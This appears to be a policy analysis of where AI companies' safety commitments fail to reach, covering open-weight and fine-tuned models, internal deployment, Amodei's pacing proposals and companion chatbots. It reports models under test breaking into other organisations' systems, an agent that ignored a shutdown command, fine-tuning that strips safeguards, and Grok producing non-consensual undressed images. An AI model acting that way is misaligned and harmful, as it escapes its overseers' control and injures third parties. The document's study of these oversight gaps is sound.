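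This monitoring doesn't require anyone to show that a model has long-range autonomy. Its threshold, "at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra", is also better than most of those in the pledges because it stays the same when a stronger model comes out. But OpenAI still decides which models are as capable as Astra, and it can change a practice more easily than a published framework.

### Altered and open-weight versions

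The model in use often differs from the one that was tested, though most promises about testing are written as if they were the same. Developers keep training a model after the first tests, customers fine-tune it on their own data, and anyone with the weights of an open model can change it however they like.

Even a careful safety test can use a different version of a model from the one released. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had outside experts spend 3,526 hours attacking a filter that blocks dangerous hacking requests. The experts tested the filter with earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 Thinking in December and ending with GPT-5.2-Codex in January. In one part of the exercise, they filed 279 reports of content they said the filter should have blocked, and reviewers upheld 132 of them.

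OpenAI noted that a newer model could change some of these results, though probably not by much. That seems reasonable for this test, which mainly targeted the filter, but the argument would be weaker for a test of whether the model itself would help with an attack. The British and American government testers got early access to GPT-5.3-Codex itself, so the card contains results for two sets of models, and readers have to check which models each result covers.

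Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can greatly change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the model did not mention to the user. Unlike the original, the fine-tuned model gave hostile or harmful answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code. Nobody had trained it to be hostile, so a customer who fine-tuned a model for some narrow purpose might not think to check for this.

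OpenAI's newer framework partly covers changes of this sort. If further training materially changes the capabilities of a model that falls under the EU's rules, the company will update its report on that model. Every six months, it will also consider updating the reports on its most capable models. But it won't treat an update as necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice.

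The one-month exception saves work on a model that is about to be replaced. But customers may keep using the older model for a year, because switching takes work. Its report could then stay out of date that whole time, unless something else prompts an update.

A developer can reject dangerous training data when customers fine-tune a closed model through its own service, but not when they fine-tune a downloaded copy of an open one. A modest amount of further training tends to remove the safeguards that developers add at the end of training, such as teaching a model to refuse certain requests. So even if an open model refuses dangerous requests when it is tested on release day, other people can make a version that doesn't.

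One response is to test the most dangerous version of a model before release. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. It reported that even this version stayed below its High level. This result is much more useful than a refusal rate because it depends on what the model can do without safeguards, but it is limited by the methods available in August 2025. OpenAI's newer framework treats a single round of such testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better techniques may later reveal more capability.

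Another response is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, also from August 2025, researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere removed text related to biological threats from a model's training data. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than safeguards added afterwards usually withstand. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. They were also small by commercial standards, so the method may not work as well on frontier models.

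Some safeguards survive modification much better than others, and a commitment only to "test before release" doesn't distinguish between them. For open models, the commitment should require testing a version that someone has tried hard to make dangerous. Responsibility for versions made by others is harder to assign, because the person who alters an open model has usually signed no commitment and the original developer may never hear of the change. European law places some duties on those who modify a model, but the voluntary commitments mostly don't cover them.

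### Specialised biology models

Developers train some models on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them to predict protein shapes or design new enzymes, but a few of the same abilities could help someone design something harmful. The Seoul definition excludes these models because they are not general-purpose. Many also come from universities and research institutes that never signed a commitment, so extending the definition alone would not cover them. They usually need far less computing power than a large chatbot, so most fall below a compute threshold.

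Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, surveyed 375 biology models and reported in 2025 that only about 3% of them, or roughly eleven, had any safeguards. Most biology models do nothing dangerous, and a tool that predicts how a known protein folds may not need a safeguard, so the number of risky models without safeguards matters more than the overall percentage.

In 2025 a second study, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 of the most advanced biological tools for their potential for misuse. It put 13 of them (23%) in the group that most needs attention, and eight of those were fully open. The study rated potential for misuse while Epoch counted safeguards, so the two percentages can't simply be combined. Together, the studies suggest that the worrying group is small enough to deal with model by model, and that a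 safeguard added after release would come too late for more than half of it.

Developers can build in protection during training by leaving out dangerous data. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants when it trained Evo 2, a large open DNA model, in 2025. Other researchers later found that further training could restore some of the missing ability. Leaving data out still raises the skill and effort needed for misuse, but a commitment shouldn't treat that protection as permanent.

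Scientists have a serious argument against heavy rules here. Many of these models come from small academic teams that couldn't pay for the testing OpenAI does, and a requirement to test every model could stop useful medical research while barely reducing risk. This is a good reason to limit a commitment to the most capable tools. Funders and journals may be better placed than governments to ask for one, since academic teams already depend on them.

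The large companies' commitments reach specialised biology models in one indirect way. OpenAI's framework puts a model in its top tier for biological risk if someone could connect it to tools and equipment and have it complete a dangerous project without human help. Under that wording, a chatbot that can operate a specialised biology model could be covered, even though the biology model on its own is not.

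### Government and military versions

Promises tied to public releases don't apply to a model that only a government can use. For example, the July 2023 promise to red-team models covers "major public releases", so a version built for an intelligence agency isn't covered, even if it is stronger than anything on sale.

Companies also write exceptions into their own rules. In 2024 Anthropic said it would adjust its usage policy for selected government agencies, for example to allow them to analyse foreign intelligence. In 2025 it announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers. These models refuse less often when handling classified material. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave. It noted that the document covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

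Such exceptions allow work that a public app's filters would interfere with. For example, an analyst who studies a terrorist group's plans needs a model that will discuss them. But Anthropic has disclosed publicly that different rules apply to some models without disclosing all of those rules, so outsiders can't see what replaced the ordinary safeguards.

Anthropic did keep some limits, and these led to a dispute with the Pentagon early in 2026. The company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current models are not reliable enough, or for mass surveillance of Americans, which it argued is incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and thought a supplier should not decide which missions to allow. When Anthropic kept its limits, the Pentagon blacklisted it.

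The rest of the government did not entirely stop working with Anthropic. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* links to a story about the company expanding its work with the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, despite the blacklist.

In June 2026 President Trump turned part of the Pentagon's position into general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to make sure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that their people depend on for missions, or "materially modify" one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must do this through contract clauses or other means.

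The policy requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against it, including subcontractors. An agency head can waive this requirement for up to a year if the relationship is necessary for national security, but must report the waiver to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

Requiring approval for material changes to the army's version of a model creates a conflict with safety commitments, which the memorandum doesn't resolve. Many safeguards depend on the developer being able to act after release, for instance by tightening a filter or withdrawing a dangerous model. Suppose a company finds a serious fault in a model that both the public and the army use. It can fix the public version the same afternoon, but if the fix is a material change, the army's version has to wait for approval. If the company has also promised to withdraw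 any model whose risks it can't control, it may be unable to keep that promise for the army's version.

The government's concern is still legitimate. Soldiers who rely on a system in the middle of an operation could die if a supplier switched it off or changed its behaviour without warning, and an enemy who took over the supplier's controls could do the same deliberately. The memorandum also requires agencies to test the systems they adopt and to follow the law on surveillance and civil liberties, so the military versions still have safeguards, but the agency is responsible for them instead of the developer.

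Government models are harder for outsiders to check. The memorandum calls for a classified annex, and the standard testing methods are to be published only "where appropriate". A company could reduce the gap in safety coverage without revealing secrets by saying publicly which of its commitments still apply to its government models, and by agreeing on a fast approval procedure for urgent safety fixes before it signs the contract.

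### A checklist for a company's model list

A check for releases that fall outside a company's commitments can start by comparing the company's own list of available models, including those it offers only to developers, with its system cards and framework.

1. Mark every model that has no card of its own. If the company's reason is that the model isn't at the frontier, look up which definition of "frontier" it is using and whether that definition existed before the release.
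2. Compare the date on which outsiders first had access with the date of the full card. Count previews and experimental versions as releases.
3. For each safeguard in the framework, write down every condition that has to be met before it applies. Then check whether the company has a real test for each condition or relies on its own judgement.
4. Read the notes in the card for new interpretations of the framework, especially ones that exempt the model in question.
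5. Check which version each tester had, and whether the company has trained the model further since then.
6. For an open-weight model, look for a test of a version that someone deliberately tried to make dangerous. A high refusal rate is not a substitute.
7. Search for specialised models, such as those for biology, that the company or its research partners publish separately from its main products.
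8. Ask whether there are government versions, which of the public commitments cover them, and who has to approve a safety fix.

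## Models used only inside the company

Developers usually keep their newest model inside the company for weeks or months before any customer can use it. During that time, staff test it, correct its faults and use it in their own projects. Some models never go on sale. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. Safety commitments that apply only to public releases don't cover internal deployment.

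Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March, its engineers start using it on 10 March, and the public gets it on 1 June with a full safety report. The company has kept its promise to test and report before release. But its engineers had already been using the model for 83 days, perhaps with access to the company's code and computers, and the promise didn't require anyone to assess the model before that use. If the company cancels the release, it never has to publish the report.

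In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That kept the model away from people who might misuse it. But such decisions also mean that the models a company worries about most are the most likely to stay inside the company, where release promises don't apply. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, who say both companies hold unreleased models far more capable than any they have shipped. The article is a repost from the blog ZeroHedge, so the claim deserves some caution.

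Applying safety commitments only once a model is released made more sense when models mostly answered questions. Employees are fewer than customers and easier to vet, and a company can switch off a model that runs only on its own machines. But a model that can act on computer systems can do damage without a malicious user, and a thief who steals a model gets the same abilities whether or not it has been released.

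### When models do the research

Internal use also matters more as models do more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This figure alone is weak evidence of how fast research is moving, because more code doesn't necessarily mean better models.

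METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has produced a more direct estimate. Anthropic invited METR researchers to review internal data and interview staff. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier, and that much of the speedup came from AI itself, according to an Associated Press story on WPXI. Freedom Bunker puts AI's share of the speedup at perhaps 80%. If the causes add up, the models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as a year earlier without AI's help. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

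A promise tied to release is weaker under these conditions for two reasons. More progress happens between releases, so by the time a safety report comes out, the company has already moved past the model it describes. A model can also affect the public without being released. If an internal model with a subtle fault selects the training data for its successor, the fault may carry over, and the release tests will cover only the successor.

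### The 2026 incidents

In 2026, four developers found that models being tested had broken into other organisations' systems. KTVU lists the dates when the cases became known.

| Developer | What its models did | Stage | When the developer's role became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | Under test; one model public, one unreleased | 21 July, a week after Hugging Face detected the intrusion |
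| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | Under test | 30 July, after staff reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | Broke into another company | Under test by an outside firm, Irregular | 5 August |
| Google | Broke into three companies in May | Under test | 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal |

A promise to test models before release would not have prevented these breaches, because they happened during testing. Such a promise could even have been the reason for the tests. A commitment therefore has to cover how a company contains a model during a test, as well as whether it runs the test.

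OpenAI's case also shows why a drafter shouldn't limit the duty to unreleased models. One of the two models was already public, but its release did not make the later test safe. A clause about "internal use of any frontier model" would have covered both models.

The incidents are weaker evidence about ordinary office use, such as a model helping an engineer tidy up code. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave its model internet access, and companies that test hacking ability ask their models to attack something. Still, the problem wasn't confined to one careless setup. Freedom Bunker reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in late July, in 10 of 122 test runs, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of those actions. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* describes an OpenAI agent that didn't respond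 to a shutdown command, so staff had to stop it by hand.

In Google's case, the breaches took place in May and the public heard about them four months later, after a newspaper asked. A promise to publish a report at release wouldn't have made Google tell anyone sooner.

### What company frameworks require before internal use

The Seoul commitments, which all four of these developers signed, left each company to decide what its framework would require before staff could use a model.

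The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed how unclear OpenAI's rules are on internal use of models below its Critical level. The company's newer monitoring of internal deployments starts once a model is already in use, so it can't replace an assessment beforehand. OpenAI publishes most of its information about a model at launch.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, provides for a risk report every three to six months, in addition to reports on particular models. Unlike a system card published at launch, a scheduled report can cover a model that never goes on sale, but it might appear months after staff began using the model. The blogger Zvi explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that executives, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company can also veto big advances in capability. Zvi reads the policy as a plan rather than a set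 of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

Google planned to publish the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro only once the model became generally available. On that schedule, a model that Google used only internally would get no card.

A company could use a model internally for a year before the government's voluntary early-access window opened, so the window doesn't cover that use either.

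### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed closing much of this gap by law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outsiders with access like an employee's), a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a link between capability and safety. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News.

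The first principle would change when companies have to assess risks. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that they would have to do so every time they began developing a new frontier model or deploying one internally. The assessments would cover alignment, monitoring and security, and companies would have to disclose serious incidents that their models caused.

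The two assessments would have to work differently, since there is no model to test when training begins. At that point a company can only predict the model's capabilities from the planned compute and the results of earlier models, and check that it can protect the weights. By the time internal use begins, the company can test the model itself. A law that required only the first assessment would rely entirely on forecasts to judge the model's capabilities.

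Under the second principle, government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models, and the authorities could block training or internal use as well as commercial release. Auditors would also simulate attacks to test how well a company protects its model weights from theft.

The speed limit, the newest of the five ideas, targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. Amodei treats this as a spectrum. At one end, companies have used models for years for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other end, which he calls "full" recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor, and that model the next, without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company would be unwise to let it.

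Dario Amodei would set a waiting period, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not be used to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Häggström (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

During the wait, a company could still use its previous model for capability research while people studied the new one. The wait could still slow that research noticeably. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and its next major models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, 48 days later. Release dates aren't the dates training ended, but at that pace a newer model might appear before the wait on the last one was over.

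The fifth principle would let the authorities block the training or deployment of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A few hours after the essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a similar idea. According to Deutscher, they wrote that progress past successive thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

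### What Anthropic already does

Anthropic's own measures are weaker than the law Amodei proposes, and several are still plans or trials. The company has begun to assess risks when it trains models and uses them internally, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Before a more powerful training run, the assessment is approved by one Anthropic executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the safety framework, according to Freedom Bunker. The proposed law would give part of that role to outsiders.

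Besides limiting the internal use of one model, Anthropic will extend its delay to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January, according to the Reuters article *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* in The Standard. OpenAI wrote that it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training before using a model that advances the frontier in research aimed at making future models more capable. Mathur reports that work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use, and that the company may lengthen the wait over time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

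The trial covers some models that the proposed law might not. A model slightly better than the previous best would advance the frontier, so the trial's 14 days would apply, but it might not have the "significantly greater" capabilities required for the proposed law's 60 to 90 days.

The wording of the trial also leaves some questions open. The clock starts after training, but companies can use partly trained versions of a model before then, and the sentence doesn't mention them. Anthropic decides whether a model advances the frontier and whether a piece of research is "aimed at" capability. The second can be hard to judge because, for example, a better method for checking a model's answers could make the next model both safer and more capable.

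### Objections and replies

Some critics think such rules would protect the companies that already lead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, argued that incumbent laboratories, with their many lawyers, would write the rules themselves and shut out newcomers. He also objected that Amodei had a plan for aligning AI but not for aligning the officials who could stop it. Freedom Bunker reports his remarks, along with the complaint that the law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones.

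Small companies would be exempt, which partly answers the objection. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its policy framework of June 2026, would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by developers with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. A startup could grow for a long time before it met both tests. The objection is more convincing for a company about to meet them, which would have to build a compliance department while trying to catch up.

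The waiting period could hurt the leading company most. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader is 90 days ahead and no other company waits, a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most or all of its lead, while a 14-day wait would use up at most about a sixth. If every company waits equally long, their relative positions might hardly change. This explains why Anthropic would accept a longer wait by law than it has adopted on its own, though critics can fairly call that self-interested.

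A common rule wouldn't hold back Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are six to 12 months behind. According to InfoCom, he wants to protect the lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off remote access to data centres. The case for a long wait is weaker if those controls fail.

Another worry is that a wait would slow defensive work. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, many of them found by its models. A ban on all internal use would take the best tool away from the people who do that work. Both the trial and the proposed law avoid this by restricting only work on the capabilities of future models. Slower progress on those capabilities could still delay better defensive tools.

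The exemption is risky because a model that can search a company's systems for weaknesses needs a lot of access, and its defensive task does not make it any safer in the first two weeks. Anthropic requires clearance for internal use first, so the quality of the assessment behind that clearance matters more than the length of the wait.

People who worry about AI risk most often complain that the measures do far too little. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond Anthropic's control. Six waits of 14 days would then gain at most 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should stop instead. On the same assumption, the proposed legal wait would gain at most 360 to 540 days. Nobody knows whether six is the right number, but the time gained depends heavily on the length of each wait and on whether work done with older models continues.

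Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, called even the longer waits "too fast", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that anyone can reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be. They fear that case-by-case approval would let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Unreliable judgment is a serious problem for risk assessments at the start of training, which depend most on prediction. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligent AI.

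Amodei replies that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. On this view, the wait only has to be long enough for people to understand each new model. Whether 60 days is enough is an empirical question, and the main protection if it is too short is the agency's power to extend the wait.

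Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI liked many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. He pointed to the company's draft bill from October, which would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, but that no other agency could suspend its development or internal use. A model that only sped up research inside a company would probably not count as an imminent risk.

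Bullock called the same draft "pretty reasonable" in October, though weaker than a rival bill. His doubts are still fair, because the November essay proposes powers over internal use that Anthropic's own bill would have restricted. Amodei has promised to make the new principles one of his top priorities, so Anthropic's position on the next federal bill will be better evidence than either document.

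### Choices for a drafter

Someone who wants a commitment to cover internal use first has to choose the event that triggers the duty.

| Trigger | What it catches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | Risks of theft, and weak plans for containing the model | No model to test yet |
| First test that lets the model act on computer systems | Breaches like those of 2026 | Needs a clear line between a small check and a full test |
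| First use by staff outside the training and testing teams | Ordinary internal deployment | Arrives too late for harm during testing |
| First use in research on future models | AI that speeds up AI development | Depends on how the company labels the research |

A good clause probably needs at least two triggers, such as the start of training and the first test in which the model can act. The company should also reassess an internally used model when giving it much wider access, because a model that can run code poses more risks than one that only suggests it.

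A restriction can also depend on who uses the model. Albergotti reported in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) that on 12 June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to limit its most powerful models to US nationals, including among its own employees. The order could take effect inside the company without a model being released first.

The drafter then has to decide who sees the assessment. If only an executive sees it, the company can move quickly, but outsiders learn nothing. Anthropic's October draft would have given outside evaluators 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. California's SB 53, while still a bill in 2025, called for incident reports within 15 days and confidential sharing of internal assessments, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. In a voluntary commitment, a company could likewise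 promise to notify a government institute confidentially when internal use begins and to publish a summary later.

The public summary needs a deadline that doesn't depend on release. A deadline of "at release or six months after first internal use, whichever comes first" would cover a model that the company never sells. Six months is long enough to keep a planned product launch secret from competitors, though a company might reasonably want longer for security flaws it hasn't fixed.

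Protecting trade secrets is the hardest part, because a useful assessment may describe training methods that would be very valuable to a rival. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi observes that concern for intellectual property has already kept outside evaluators from seeing everything an employee would. He also worries that a company could write a document just to satisfy a reporting rule, and asks who would audit it.

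A commitment can let the company remove trade secrets from the public version while an evaluator reads the whole text. The evaluator should be free to say publicly whether the removed material changes the conclusion, without describing it. The company shouldn't have final approval of that statement, because it may most want to remove the passages that matter most for safety.

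## Companion chatbots, image generators and other consumer products

OpenAI's safety framework covers the models behind ChatGPT and requires the company to test them for help with biological weapons and hacking. It doesn't require OpenAI to find out whether a 15-year-old who talks to ChatGPT every night is becoming dependent on it, because dependence isn't one of the harms the framework lists.

Other frontier commitments have similar lists. The September 2026 Accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the Seoul signatories promised frameworks for severe risks. Emotional dependence, encouragement of self-harm and fake sexual images mostly fall under separate pledges or no pledge at all.

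### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

A company can narrow a commitment by dropping a type of harm, even if the commitment still covers the same models. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its commitments in April 2025.

The first version of OpenAI's framework covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower in every category. OpenAI applied the persuasion category in 2024, when it rated GPT-4o medium.

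The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigned persuasion instead to the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

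OpenAI explained in the framework that the document now covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company judged that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It added that many of these risks need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling where content comes from.

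A risk must meet five criteria to be tracked. There must be a plausible path from the capability to the harm, and a way to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI didn't specify which criterion persuasion failed. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi could find only one technical explanation, which was that persuasion failed the last criterion. He saw some sense in this, because there is less reason to block a release over a harm that people can deal with after it starts. But he thought persuasion might be very hard to stop or undo once it began.

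Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. This slightly overstates the change, because OpenAI kept usage rules against both. But those rules apply to customers after they have the model, whereas the old category could stop a release.

The same criteria would probably exclude emotional dependence. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate suggests that a small change in how the model answers these people could affect thousands of them, the scale in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. It doesn't show that ChatGPT caused any of their distress.

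Even so, the last criterion would be hard to meet, because the harm would build up one person at a time and OpenAI could change the model's behaviour along the way. Adding "emotional dependence" to a list of harms might change nothing if the definition of severity is still one written for weapons.

That October, OpenAI also announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. These tests are separate from the framework's thresholds, so the framework doesn't require OpenAI to hold back a model that does badly on them.

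### Companion chatbots and services used by minors

A companion chatbot is one that people use for friendship, romance or role play. Some apps, such as Character.AI and Replika, are made for this, but many people use ChatGPT in much the same way.

The broadest industry pledge on child safety covers only sexual harms. Ten companies signed its principles in April 2024, and an eleventh, Invoke, joined in July. The principles were drawn up by Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, which works on responsible technology. They concern AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "other sexual harms against children" (Thorn, 2024), so they apply to a chatbot that helps an adult groom a child but not to one that encourages a child to hide suicidal thoughts from her parents. Character.AI's developer has not signed them.

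Even on sexual content, signing the principles didn't determine what a company allowed its chatbots to do. Meta signed in April 2024, but in August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages. It is debatable whether such conversations count as a sexual harm under the principles, but few parents would have expected a signatory to permit them.

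Companies have mostly added protections against dependence and self-harm one at a time, often after a lawsuit. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility. In September it introduced parental controls, which let a parent set hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT and can alert the parent to signs of acute distress. In November, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, after several families had sued the company.

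OpenAI's parental controls work through linked ChatGPT accounts, so a teenager who talks to the same model through another company's app doesn't have them.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their companion chatbots' effects on children. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC also asked how they make money from keeping users engaged and how they enforce age limits. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which it can use without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The FTC could learn from the answers which protections exist, but the orders didn't require the companies to add any.

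California went further with SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. The law defines a companion chatbot by function, as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service, business tasks or technical help, along with most video-game characters. OpenAI would find it hard to claim the exemption for ChatGPT, because people use it for more than tasks like spreadsheets.

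The duties fall on the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to users. Every operator needs a published protocol for handling suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, take reasonable steps against sexually explicit images, and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

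The word "knows" weakens these extra duties, because an operator that never checks ages will know about fewer minors and so will owe the duties less often. The reminder also comes only after a long session, so a boy who talks to a chatbot for two hours and 50 minutes every evening, almost 20 hours a week, may never get one.

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, also define their scope by what the product does. Its internet regulator's December 2025 draft applied to services that imitate human personality and engage people emotionally. The draft called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a guardian's consent before a minor could use a service for emotional companionship, and a human to take over when a user raised suicide. The boy in the example would get the two-hour reminder. But continuous use is a crude measure of dependence, since someone can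 rely heavily on a chatbot through dozens of short exchanges.

The European Union has the lightest duty of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This helps people who might be fooled, but it probably does little for someone who knows the companion is software and has become attached to it anyway.

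British law reached chatbots almost by accident. Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for social networks, search engines and pornography sites. In February the media regulator, Ofcom (2026), explained that a chatbot falls outside the Act altogether if it meets three conditions:

- its users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other;
- it doesn't search multiple websites or databases to answer;
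- it can't generate pornographic content.

A companion app that only exchanges text with one user at a time could easily meet all three. If the app can also produce pornography, its provider has to check users' ages, but the Act still doesn't regulate what the chatbot tells an adult about self-harm in a private conversation. That helps explain why GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety* covers an investigation of a companion chatbot run by Novi alongside concerns about children seeing pornography. Later in February the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. Those duties would not cover much of the advice that could harm a lonely user, because that advice is legal.

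### Image and video generators

Two sets of pledges from 2024 deal with sexual images. The Thorn principles aim to protect children. The other set, which several companies made to the White House in September, covers image-based sexual abuse, including intimate pictures of adults made or shared without their consent. Few companies made both sets of pledges.

| Company | Thorn principles (children) | White House pledges on AI models and data (adults and children) |
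|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed | All three promises |
| Adobe, Cohere | Not signed | All three promises |
| Common Crawl | Not signed | Data sourcing only |
| Amazon, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Mistral AI, Stability AI | Signed | None |
| xAI | Not signed | None |

The three promises the White House (2024) set out are to source training data responsibly and guard it against abusive images, to stress-test models during development, and to remove nude images from training data. The third applies only "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". A developer could reasonably keep nude images for a medical model, but each developer decides for itself when removal is appropriate. Google and Meta made none of the three promises, although the White House praised both for action on their platforms, such as Google's changes to its search engine.

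Stability AI, which develops widely used image generators, promised to guard against abuse images of children but not of adults. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told The 19th (2024) that voluntary commitments can let companies choose the standards by which they are judged.

Thorn at least publishes some of the results. Civitai, a site that hosts image models made by other people, reported no new progress in October 2024 because it had other priorities. By January 2025 it had removed 183 models optimized for making child abuse images and banned more than 17,000 accounts, but it still didn't assess new models before hosting them (Thorn, 2025). The companies supplied these figures, and Thorn did not verify them. Thorn has since moved to yearly reports for companies that choose to take part.

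The same reports include a small example of protection differing between one company's products. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, had built its own system for monitoring prompts, but Thorn still wanted it to expand user reporting in its open-source version.

The biggest failure came from xAI, a company on neither list. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, xAI's Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the resulting images in public replies. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, but they did not protect the people in the photographs.

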